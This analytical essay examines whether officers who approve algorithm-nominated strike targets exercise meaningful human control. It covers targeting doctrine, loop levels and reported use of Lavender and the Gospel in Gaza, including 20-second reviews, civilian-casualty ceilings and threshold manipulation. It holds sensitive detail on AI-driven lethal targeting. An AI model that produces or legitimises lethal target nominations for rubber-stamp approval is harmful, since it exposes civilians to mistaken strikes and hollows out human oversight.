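# Meaningful human control over lethal force when people approve targets chosen by algorithms

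## How a strike is approved and what human control was meant to secure

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have enough information, time, authority and responsibility over an attack for it to count as their decision. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 because they feared machines that would select and attack targets by themselves. Since then armed forces have adopted a different kind of software, decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly proposed people and buildings to strike in Gaza. A person always approves the strike with such systems, so the argument is about how much control that approval provides. Knowing how many people normally approve a strike and what each of them has looked at helps in following that argument.

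### One target, from suspicion to strike

Suppose analysts suspect that an armed group keeps rockets in a certain warehouse. Military doctrine manuals set out what staffs should do next. The American manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes a cycle of six phases, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes much the same cycle. An army under pressure may act differently.

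The targeting cycle starts before anyone has identified a specific target. A commander sets objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and decides which approvals to delegate. Staff then collect intelligence from satellite pictures, radar, intercepted calls and drone video. Software is first used at this stage, because sensors now gather more than analysts can go through by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes models that pick out tanks and soldiers in live sensor feeds, analyse phone calls and social-media posts, and draft briefings for analysts.

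Next, an analyst or a software system proposes the warehouse as a target. It is now a nomination, a person or place that has been proposed as a target but not yet approved. Staff open an electronic folder on it and record what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. A program might score thousands of buildings on how closely they resemble known rocket stores and nominate those that score above a threshold.

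The American manual describes two checks on a target, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies review whether the staff have understood what the target is. Vetting every target would overload the agencies, so it is optional, and the commander requests it when the risk of a mistaken description is high. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. Validation applies to every candidate on this route. A board or similar body confirms that the target complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when troops may use force. In NATO the commander chairs this board or delegates the chair, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. NATO's definition of validation also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind the target, so this is the natural place for corroboration, meaning evidence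 for a nomination that does not come from the system that made it. Validation is also the first point at which a person formally affirms that this warehouse is a lawful target.

Specialists then match a weapon to the building and estimate the harm to civilians around it. Computer models have done part of this work for years, predicting what a given bomb will do to a given structure. Under the American manual, the decision to strike cannot rest on a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone, and if the expected civilian harm passes a set level, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Lawyers advise throughout, but under NATO doctrine commanders remain responsible. Finally, the commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets. This second signature covers a whole list, so commanders were already approving targets in batches before any of the software now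 in dispute existed.

The person who releases the bomb may know little. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that does not represent the organisation's views, the researcher Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to hit a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. The pilot has a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. The bomb steers by satellite, so the pilot doesn't need to see the compound and in that weather probably cannot. The aircraft's computer calculates the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence or weigh the law at any point. Staff assess the damage afterwards, but with poor visibility and no access to the ground they may learn only whether the bomb hit.

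There is less time for this process when a target turns up during an operation, usually within the current 24 hours, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff provide a quicker sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Validation still comes before the strike, but staff may know less about the target. Where one aircraft can both find and hit it, there is much less coordination and approval.

### Three legal rules

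The reviews along the way exist largely to apply three rules of the law of armed conflict.

The rule of *distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. It allows them to attack a warehouse that holds rockets but not one that holds flour.

*Proportionality.* Even when a target is military, attackers must not strike it if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a store of rockets might justify the risk to one night watchman but not the risk to a full apartment block next door.

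The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the strike if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, they might watch a warehouse for a day, wait until the workers have gone home, and abort if a bus full of children stops outside.

Even allies disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. NATO doctrine presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally in civilian use is not helping the enemy, but the United States entered a reservation against that passage. The disagreement matters for software that produces scores, because a score indicates a degree of doubt and somebody has to decide how much doubt is tolerable.

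The legal rules bind people. Article 36 (2016), a British group that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, stresses that a machine programmed to fire at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying the law, however well it performs. A commander has to foresee the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful. On this reading, the law assumes that a person judges each attack but does not specify how thorough that judgement has to be.

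### Systems that recommend and weapons that attack

Decision-support systems date back to the 1970s, according to Wood and colleagues. Early ones used decision trees that experts built by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large datasets. These systems can sort intelligence and rank courses of action, but they do not fire weapons.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some have been in service for years. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) lists air defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which intercept incoming projectiles, and the Harpy NG, a munition that circles over an area in search of targets to dive on. People still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just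 Security, includes the complaint that people routinely lump several different classes of weapon together under that name.

Military writers often sort these systems by where the person stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person *in the loop* has to act before each attack can go ahead. A person *on the loop* supervises a weapon that will attack unless the supervisor stops it. With a person *out of the loop*, the weapon carries on after activation with no further human part in the choice of targets. The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew a finer scale, which Amoroso and Tamburrini reproduce with small changes:

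| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in the choice of target | Selects the target and starts the attack | In |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | In |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves before the attack | In |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort | On |
| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission goals beforehand | Out |

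In 2020, Amoroso and Tamburrini remarked that the debate on human control had seldom discussed Level 3, the arrangement in which an officer signs off a program's nominations. It has been neglected because of how autonomous weapons are defined. Suppose a program nominates the warehouse, an officer glances at the screen and clicks "approve", and an F-16 drops a satellite-guided bomb on the coordinates. Neither the program nor the bomb is an autonomous weapon, because the program doesn't attack anything and the bomb doesn't select its target. The American definition of a *semi-autonomous* weapon, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons meant to engage only targets "that have been selected by an operator", and the quoted wording doesn't specify how the operator must select them. The US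 Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which would ordinarily include software that only recommends targets. A human click is therefore enough to keep the whole arrangement out of the category that diplomats have spent years discussing, even if the officer gives only passive approval, which means signing off a nomination without independently assessing the evidence for it.

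Whether the people who approve strikes add something depends partly on two habits of mind. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer approves the flour warehouse because the program rated it highly. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that is correct. It can also lead to deaths, for instance when software rightly flags a school beside the target and the officer dismisses the warning. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that automation bias gets worse when a person is on the loop, with only the power to override a machine that would otherwise go ahead. A person who must approve each nomination may still have this bias, since the easiest way to handle a long queue is to keep saying yes.

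### Where the phrase came from

In early 2013 a British defence minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, a doctrine note from his own ministry had described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and had said this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a paper of April 2013, criticised the gap between the two statements. It argued that a promise of "human control" alone excluded very little, because nobody expected a weapon to operate without a human setting some limits to its mission. The paper called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, which required information, a positive act by a person to start the attack, and accountability. The required information included why a person or system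 had suggested a specific object as a target, which an officer would need to know when assessing a machine's nomination.

The wording spread quickly. That same year Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In 2014 states began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms causing needless suffering or indiscriminate harm. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, recorded that many states at the first meeting welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it.

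The phrase "meaningful human control" owed much of its appeal to its vagueness. UNIDIR observed that people with no technical training could understand it, and that governments could discuss a shared aim without having to predict where the technology would go. The law of war already contained other undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". Article 36 had left "meaningful" undefined on purpose, to mark what states still had to work out, and argued that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have been equally vague. But it held that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any real sense.

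But states could endorse the phrase and mean different things by it. UNIDIR found it used for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, and over individual attacks. A commander may have one kind of control without another, such as excellent control over a weapon but very little over how a program chose its target. Article 36 insisted on control over individual attacks because it feared that "an attack" would be interpreted more and more broadly, so that one legal judgement covered many separate strikes. The same worry arises when a person approves a batch of nominated targets, even if no autonomous weapon is involved.

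Amoroso and Tamburrini draw three purposes for human control from the debate. First, the person should act as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. Second, there should be someone to hold accountable if the attack breaks the law. Third, a moral agent, not a machine, should make decisions over human life. A signature on an approval form gives investigators someone to question, but it can prevent a mistaken strike only if the signer was in a position to notice the mistake. It is also doubtful that someone who approves a strike without weighing anything has made a decision over human life in the sense the third purpose requires.

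The United States prefers a different phrase. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a US Department of Defense directive issued five months before the British paper, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept the phrase, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. "Appropriate" lets the level vary with the situation, and American delegates in Geneva have denied that any one level suits every context, whereas "meaningful" implies a minimum. "Judgment" may also be something a commander exercised well before the strike, while "control" suggests power over the attack itself. The American requirement also applies to the weapon's design, which must allow judgement even though nobody may then exercise it.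 Human Rights Watch (2023) grants that the wording recognises the value of human judgement but counts it among the ambiguities that the revision should have resolved.

Neither phrase settles the case of the F-16 pilot. Pressing a switch when the computer indicates closely resembles the button-pushing that Article 36 did not count as control. In the ICRC post, Ekelhof also gives the opposing argument, that a pilot who has been told enough makes an informed choice about a known target. She takes neither side, and suggests it may be better to ask how the military organisation as a whole, including the people who studied and validated the target beforehand, keeps control over critical decisions. If the computer's cue instead comes earlier, at the stage where those people work, a program nominates the warehouse, an officer approves it, and everyone further along takes the approval as proof that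 somebody has examined the target. What must that officer do for the approval to be a decision?

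## What is reported and disputed about Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Most of the public evidence on that question comes from Israel's war in Gaza. On 7 October 2023 militants led by Hamas, the movement that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel's air force struck thousands of targets in the weeks that followed, and the army said at the time that software had helped to find many of them. Public knowledge of how officers approved those targets comes mostly from Israeli soldiers who spoke anonymously to reporters, and from the army's replies. Human Rights Watch studied the tools through official statements, media reports, interviews and data that the army had put online, apparently by mistake. It could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The strength of each claim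 therefore depends on how many people made it and whether they had done the work they described.

### What the tools do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets for bombing. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. According to these sources, the program sifts more data than any staff of officers could, and the targets it recommends include the private homes of suspected militants.

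A Washington Post investigation from late 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reported that developers trained an image-recognition program to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. According to the Post, an analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the army's stock of targets to strike. The Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that also takes in estimates from other programs, so the division between a tool for buildings and a tool for people may be less clear than +972 suggests.

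*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a later +972 investigation, reports that the Lavender program rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Developers give the program data on people whom the army already regards as members. The program finds features that those people share, then rates everyone else by how closely they match those features.

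Human Rights Watch identifies the method as *positive-unlabelled learning*, based on a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The talk described a tool that Human Rights Watch takes to be Lavender or a closely related system. In this kind of learning, the training data consist of known militants and a large number of people whose status nobody has established. Because the data include no group of confirmed civilians, they can't show how often the program mistakes a civilian for a militant. Somebody has to check a sample of its results by hand to estimate that.

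Three people told the Post that a person's rating could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. By late November 2023, the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people, according to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, so a new address no longer distinguished a militant from his neighbours.

The choice of training examples matters as much as the features. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on rescue workers will give high scores to other people who communicate as rescue workers do. Only one person made this claim, but it fits a second officer's account that the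 results at times included many police and civil defence staff.

In his talk, the data-science chief said that his team ranked the results and then decided where to set the threshold for nomination. Moving the threshold lengthens or shortens the list of nominations, even if no one has learned anything new about the people on it.

"Where's Daddy?" is a separate tool that tracks people whom the army has already marked. It follows their phones and alerts an officer when one of these people enters a particular place, usually the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It considers phone location too imprecise to show by itself that someone is in a particular house. One officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his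 own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. Using the list and the tracker together allows two separate errors, because the person listed may not be a militant and someone else may be carrying the phone.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as Israel's chief of staff, told an interviewer that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its AI-based target centre generated 100 a day once the army activated it in the war of May 2021. Annualised, that is a 730-fold increase, but Kochavi was comparing slow years with an 11-day war, and he was an enthusiast for the technology. His figure counts new targets and doesn't measure how many were correct.

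Figures on strikes, which +972 Magazine collected, give a steadier comparison. The daily rates here are simple division.

| Operation | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Israel was striking more than 100 targets a day well before it had the Gospel, but it struggled to keep up that rate. Intelligence sources who served in 2014 and 2021 told +972 that the air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days to three weeks at 100 to 200 strikes a day. In 2023 it kept up about three times the 2021 rate for five weeks.

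Demand for targets was also higher. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a polemical essay, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Software and broader criteria both helped to fill the gap. By the army's count, about half the targets in the first five days were "power targets", which include high-rises and public buildings. According to the Post, the army announced in early November that the Gospel had helped it to bomb 12,000 targets, but "helped" does not specify how many of them the program had nominated.

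### What six officers told +972

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with AI-generated targets. They said the army changed its targeting policy before officers changed how they used the software. In earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, find out where he lived, and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army treated every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target who could be bombed at home. The list of targets grew from a few dozen to tens of thousands, too many to check by the old procedure.

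Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its nominations by hand and found it 90% accurate in identifying an affiliation with Hamas. The army then gave officers blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and no longer required them to find out why the program had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. If this is right, officers who gave passive approval for junior suspects were following a procedure the army had authorised.

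Four of the six said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described that number as a peak, because the total changed with the threshold. He said that on days without enough high-scoring targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that they were under constant pressure to bring more targets.

The officers said that the one check left for junior suspects was whether the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. checked by listening for a male voice. He spent "20 seconds" on each target, did dozens a day, and felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An assessment of expected civilian harm still followed. The widely quoted 20 seconds is one officer's estimate for this step alone, but several people said that the step consisted only of a sex check.

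The officers also described loose checks on civilian harm. One said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. Both said nobody weighed the strikes individually. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five and then rose again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting a senior commander, and one source said it accepted about 300 in the strike on Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

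The Post cites soldiers' testimonies to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence that also put the ceiling at about 15 civilians for one low-level member, and notes that the New York Times reported 20. These similar figures make the ceilings one of the better-supported parts of the story, although the same soldiers may have talked to more than one organisation. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level target.

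A ceiling on expected civilian deaths works only if the estimate of how many people are in the building is accurate. One soldier told the Post how his unit made that estimate for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The calculation missed children who had no phone and anyone whose battery had run out.

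The officers' accounts do not fully agree on timing. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the blanket approval reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that the army did not begin tracking everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right about the dates, the blanket approval and the mass bombing of junior suspects overlapped little or not at all, though only dated strike records could settle the question.

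### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. In its reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. A longer statement from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, says that an analyst must independently examine the basis of any suggestion before an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. It says that an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm, and that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. The IDF does say that the Gospel suggests objects for the analyst to focus on.

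Parts of this are hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had already said in public. The data-science chief's 2023 talk was about machine learning "for finding new terrorists". In November 2023 the army's spokesperson said that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The following month, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the army as saying that AI helped select many targets in real time and reduced civilian casualties. There is strong evidence that the army had a program that scored people. A serving officer described one in a lecture, and separate groups of sources described Lavender that way to the Post and to +972.

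The evidence on review is weaker, partly because the army describes what its rules require while the officers describe what they did. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, observes in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that the army does not explicitly deny the 20-second review. Elliott suggests that both accounts are correct, the army's about what the tools were designed for and the officers' about how people used them under pressure.

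That reading resolves much of the conflict, but one contradiction remains. The officers say the army *permitted* them to skip examining each nomination, while the army says its binding procedure requires an examination every time. The army's statement is in the present tense and does not specify which instructions applied in late October 2023. Those instructions would show whether officers broke the rule or the army had suspended it.

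Elliott also estimates the pace of review from the army's announcements. The army reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that ten lawyers were on duty at any time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target, and he finds careful review at that speed implausible. In a comment under the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and that scholars should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. The 100 hours also came before the reported blanket approval of Lavender, and some of the targets had probably been in the target bank since before the war. The figures therefore show haste in the campaign generally but reveal little about how officers handled Lavender's nominations.

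### Was the report of seconds-long review wrong?

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many spoke anonymously, one because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Before the war, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target. In the first days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours.

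The standard of evidence fell at the same time. Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

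An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction. But according to a former senior official, reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, so a commander who wanted to be more sceptical of the software's nominations could not have identified them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) mention Lavender in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets respond to machine advice. Citing the Post, they say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

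The Post's text supports them only in part. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, and a five-hour review is a real investigation. If every nomination received at least three minutes, B. was mistaken or unusual. But the Post gives that range for the vetting that many analysts had to do, and then describes cases in which soldiers skipped it. It also combines the two systems, so it does not show how long a name from Lavender usually took. Nothing in the article disputes the 20-second report, and one of its sources describes the same male-only check, which is independent support unless that source had also talked to +972. That source said the army first cut the intelligence work in half, which he thought acceptable in a war, and then "sometimes cut all the work". On this evidence, reviews lasting only seconds were probably not universal, but "likely incorrect" is too strong.

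### Testimony from 2026

The largest new body of testimony is a documentary by Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, and Rachel Szor. Its title, *NAZA*, is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film has interviews with 24 intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's *NAZA*. In their essay on the film, *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The film has many more witnesses than the six in the Lavender investigation, but the same journalist found both groups, and outsiders can't tell how far they overlap.

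The army complained that the filmmakers had not shown it the film before the premiere. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (September 2026) presents the army's case that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that pilots have even diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. The article also reports that when the army sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths, it never intends the formula to make approval automatic. That is close to an admission that such formulas exist. It is still disputed whether anyone weighed each strike individually once the expected deaths were below the limit.

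In the opinion piece *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) doubts that the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The question is fair for anyone who testifies to what senior commanders intended. It applies less to B.'s account in the earlier investigation, because he was describing his own work.

### What the reported numbers imply

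"Several hundred" names is a reasonable sample size. If the staff drew 300 names at random and found 90% correct, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. In a list of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate means 3,700 wrong names, with a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 given the margin of error. This calculation assumes that the hand check was correct and that the list had the same error rate as the sample.

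The second assumption is doubtful because the threshold moved. In an invented example, 20,000 people score above the original threshold, and 90% of them are members. The army then lowers the threshold, adding 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 60% are members. The list now has 37,000 names and is 76% right, with 8,800 errors. If the scores mean anything, people with lower scores are less likely to be members, so the accuracy measured at one threshold does not carry over to a lower one. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, adds that there has been no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

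The size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90% figure. If 90% of the 37,000 people listed were militants, the list contained 33,300 militants. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Including Islamic Jihad's members makes 33,300 possible, but Lavender would have had to find nearly every militant in the territory. More likely, the list at its peak was less accurate than the sample, or it used a broader definition of a militant. B. said that the definition did become broader at times, and that police and civil defence staff then began to appear on the list.

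Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it does not mean that 90% of the people identified were lawful targets. The sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran ministries and a police force as well as a military wing. The army's rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas ministry is affiliated but ordinarily falls into neither category. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted the clerk as correctly identified. Abraham's article is inconsistent on this point, since it elsewhere describes the wrong 10% as people outside the military wing. Human Rights Watch points out that the law presumes people to be civilians, whereas a suspicion score comes from patterns that an algorithm has found in data. When the person is a fighter, the attacker must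 still judge the harm to everyone else in the house.

The check on the target's sex could have caught only a small share of the list's errors. Suppose one in ten of the people wrongly listed was a woman and the officer always noticed. The check would then remove 370 of 3,700 errors, raising the list's accuracy from 90% to just under 91%. The share of women is a guess, but B. said the most common mistake arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The check would have missed those errors because the officer would have heard a male voice.

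The officers may have had time for longer reviews. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours of work. The table compares longer reviews, assuming that the roughly 300 soldiers at the target centre shared the list equally and did nothing else.

| Time per name | Total work | Work per soldier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
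| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | about 123 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | about 617 hours |

Spending five hours on every name was not feasible in a fast campaign, because each soldier would have needed more than 50 twelve-hour shifts. At an hour per name, each would have needed about ten shifts. The soldiers had other work, so the reviews would have taken more shifts than this, but staff numbers alone do not explain a review as short as B.'s. If "dozens" of checks a day meant 60, he spent a total of 20 minutes a day on them.

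## The view that passive approval is not human control

The officer Abraham calls B. said he felt like a stamp of approval. Critics of targeting software take that description literally. They think someone who signs without examining anything has not decided to strike, even though the strike required the signature. Some argue that people in B.'s position will fail to notice mistakes. Others think something would be wrong even if the software made no mistakes.

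### Why a required "yes" looks safe

The psychological argument comes from Noel Sharkey, the roboticist whose scale of human control Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted. Sharkey wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) for the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. He calls Level 1, where a person picks the target, the ideal, and says Level 2, where a person chooses from a program's list, could be acceptable if the person actually deliberates. He rejects the other levels, including Level 3, where an officer approves a target the program has selected.

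Rejecting Level 3 seems odd because no attack happens until an officer approves it, and an officer who has doubts can refuse. A distracted officer at Level 3 therefore delays an attack, whereas a distracted supervisor at Level 4, who has only a short time to veto, lets it go ahead.

Sharkey replies that the officer may never have doubts. He relies on the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic thinking, which starts first and needs no effort, is fine for riding a bicycle but risky for judging a target.

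Suppose a program nominates a flour warehouse as a target, and the reviewing officer sees a satellite picture of men loading a lorry at night. People who think automatically overlook ambiguity, so the officer accepts the obvious meaning of the picture and does not look for another. They also invent intentions. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and assumes they are loading rifles. People thinking this way favour whatever has just been suggested to them, and the program has identified the warehouse as a rocket store. Finally, they ignore missing evidence, so the officer does not think to ask which bakeries the lorry supplies. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who looks hostile until a quick look around reveals the wolf hunting his goats.

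The officer may become more confident without having learned anything. If nine in ten of the program's nominations are correct, this target has a 90% chance of being a rocket store. If men load lorries at night just as often at flour stores as at rocket stores, a picture of them doing so should leave that chance at 90%. But the picture still feels like confirmation because it shows what the officer would expect to see at a rocket store.

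This kind of carelessness is hard to detect afterwards. An officer who approves 100 such nominations without reading them will be right about 90 times. A careful colleague who catches half of the ten errors and refuses no correct nominations will be right about 95 times. Their records differ by only five refusals, and staff who assess the damage from the air may never learn which approvals were mistaken.

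Sharkey makes a good case against hurried approval but a weaker one against approval as such, because his line between Level 2 and Level 3 is less firm than his verdicts suggest. He warns that a ranked list tempts people to accept the top target, which turns choosing (Level 2) into approving (Level 3). By the same reasoning, an officer at Level 3 with an hour to spare, the raw intelligence and no queue could deliberate as well as someone choosing from a list, but Sharkey does not allow for this. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which people at Level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. That is evidence of a tendency, but does not prove that no arrangement could counter it. His combat example, the American Patriot system, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003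 (he gives the year as 2004), killing three airmen. He uses it to illustrate the short veto time at Level 4, so it has little bearing on Level 3.

### What the officer gets to see

More time would help with the habits Sharkey describes, but it would help less if the problem lies in what the officer is shown. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that a system that takes part in selecting targets also shapes how its operator thinks. The common assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool whose user stays in charge is reasonable for a rifle, but she thinks it fails for such a system. She borrows the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's term "cognitive assemblage" for people and machines whose decisions continually affect one another. On this account, the officer is one component of the system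 rather than someone controlling it from outside.

One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let ground vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software searches sensor data and lists "objects of interest" for the operator to choose from. The army stresses that ATLAS does not determine whether an object is hostile and cannot fire. An army engineer compared it to having an extra soldier in the tank.

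Schwarz replies that the ethical difficulty lies in how targets are selected before anyone pulls the trigger. The software has already narrowed the options by the time the operator chooses, so the operator can refuse an item on the list but is poorly placed to ask what was left out, or why. She adds that engineers can specify the result they want from a neural network without being able to follow how it gets there. ATLAS, as she describes it, works at Sharkey's Level 2, so her objection covers an arrangement that he was willing to consider. It also fits a former senior official's account of Gaza, in which reports to the leadership did not indicate which findings came from an algorithm.

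It is harder to say how much a system can shape what a person sees before it is too much. Any intelligence staff selects what a commander sees, and a paper folder can mislead as thoroughly as a screen. Schwarz answers that the results of faster and more complex processing must be simplified more before a person can use them, which leaves more room for the system to direct the person's attention. That is plausible, but it is a difference of degree and doesn't give an army a limit to follow. Corroboration partly answers the objection, because an officer who can call an informant or send a drone to watch the warehouse gets evidence that the program did not select. The drone's evidence adds much less if the same program also tells it where to look and labels what it films.

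### An objection that does not depend on mistakes

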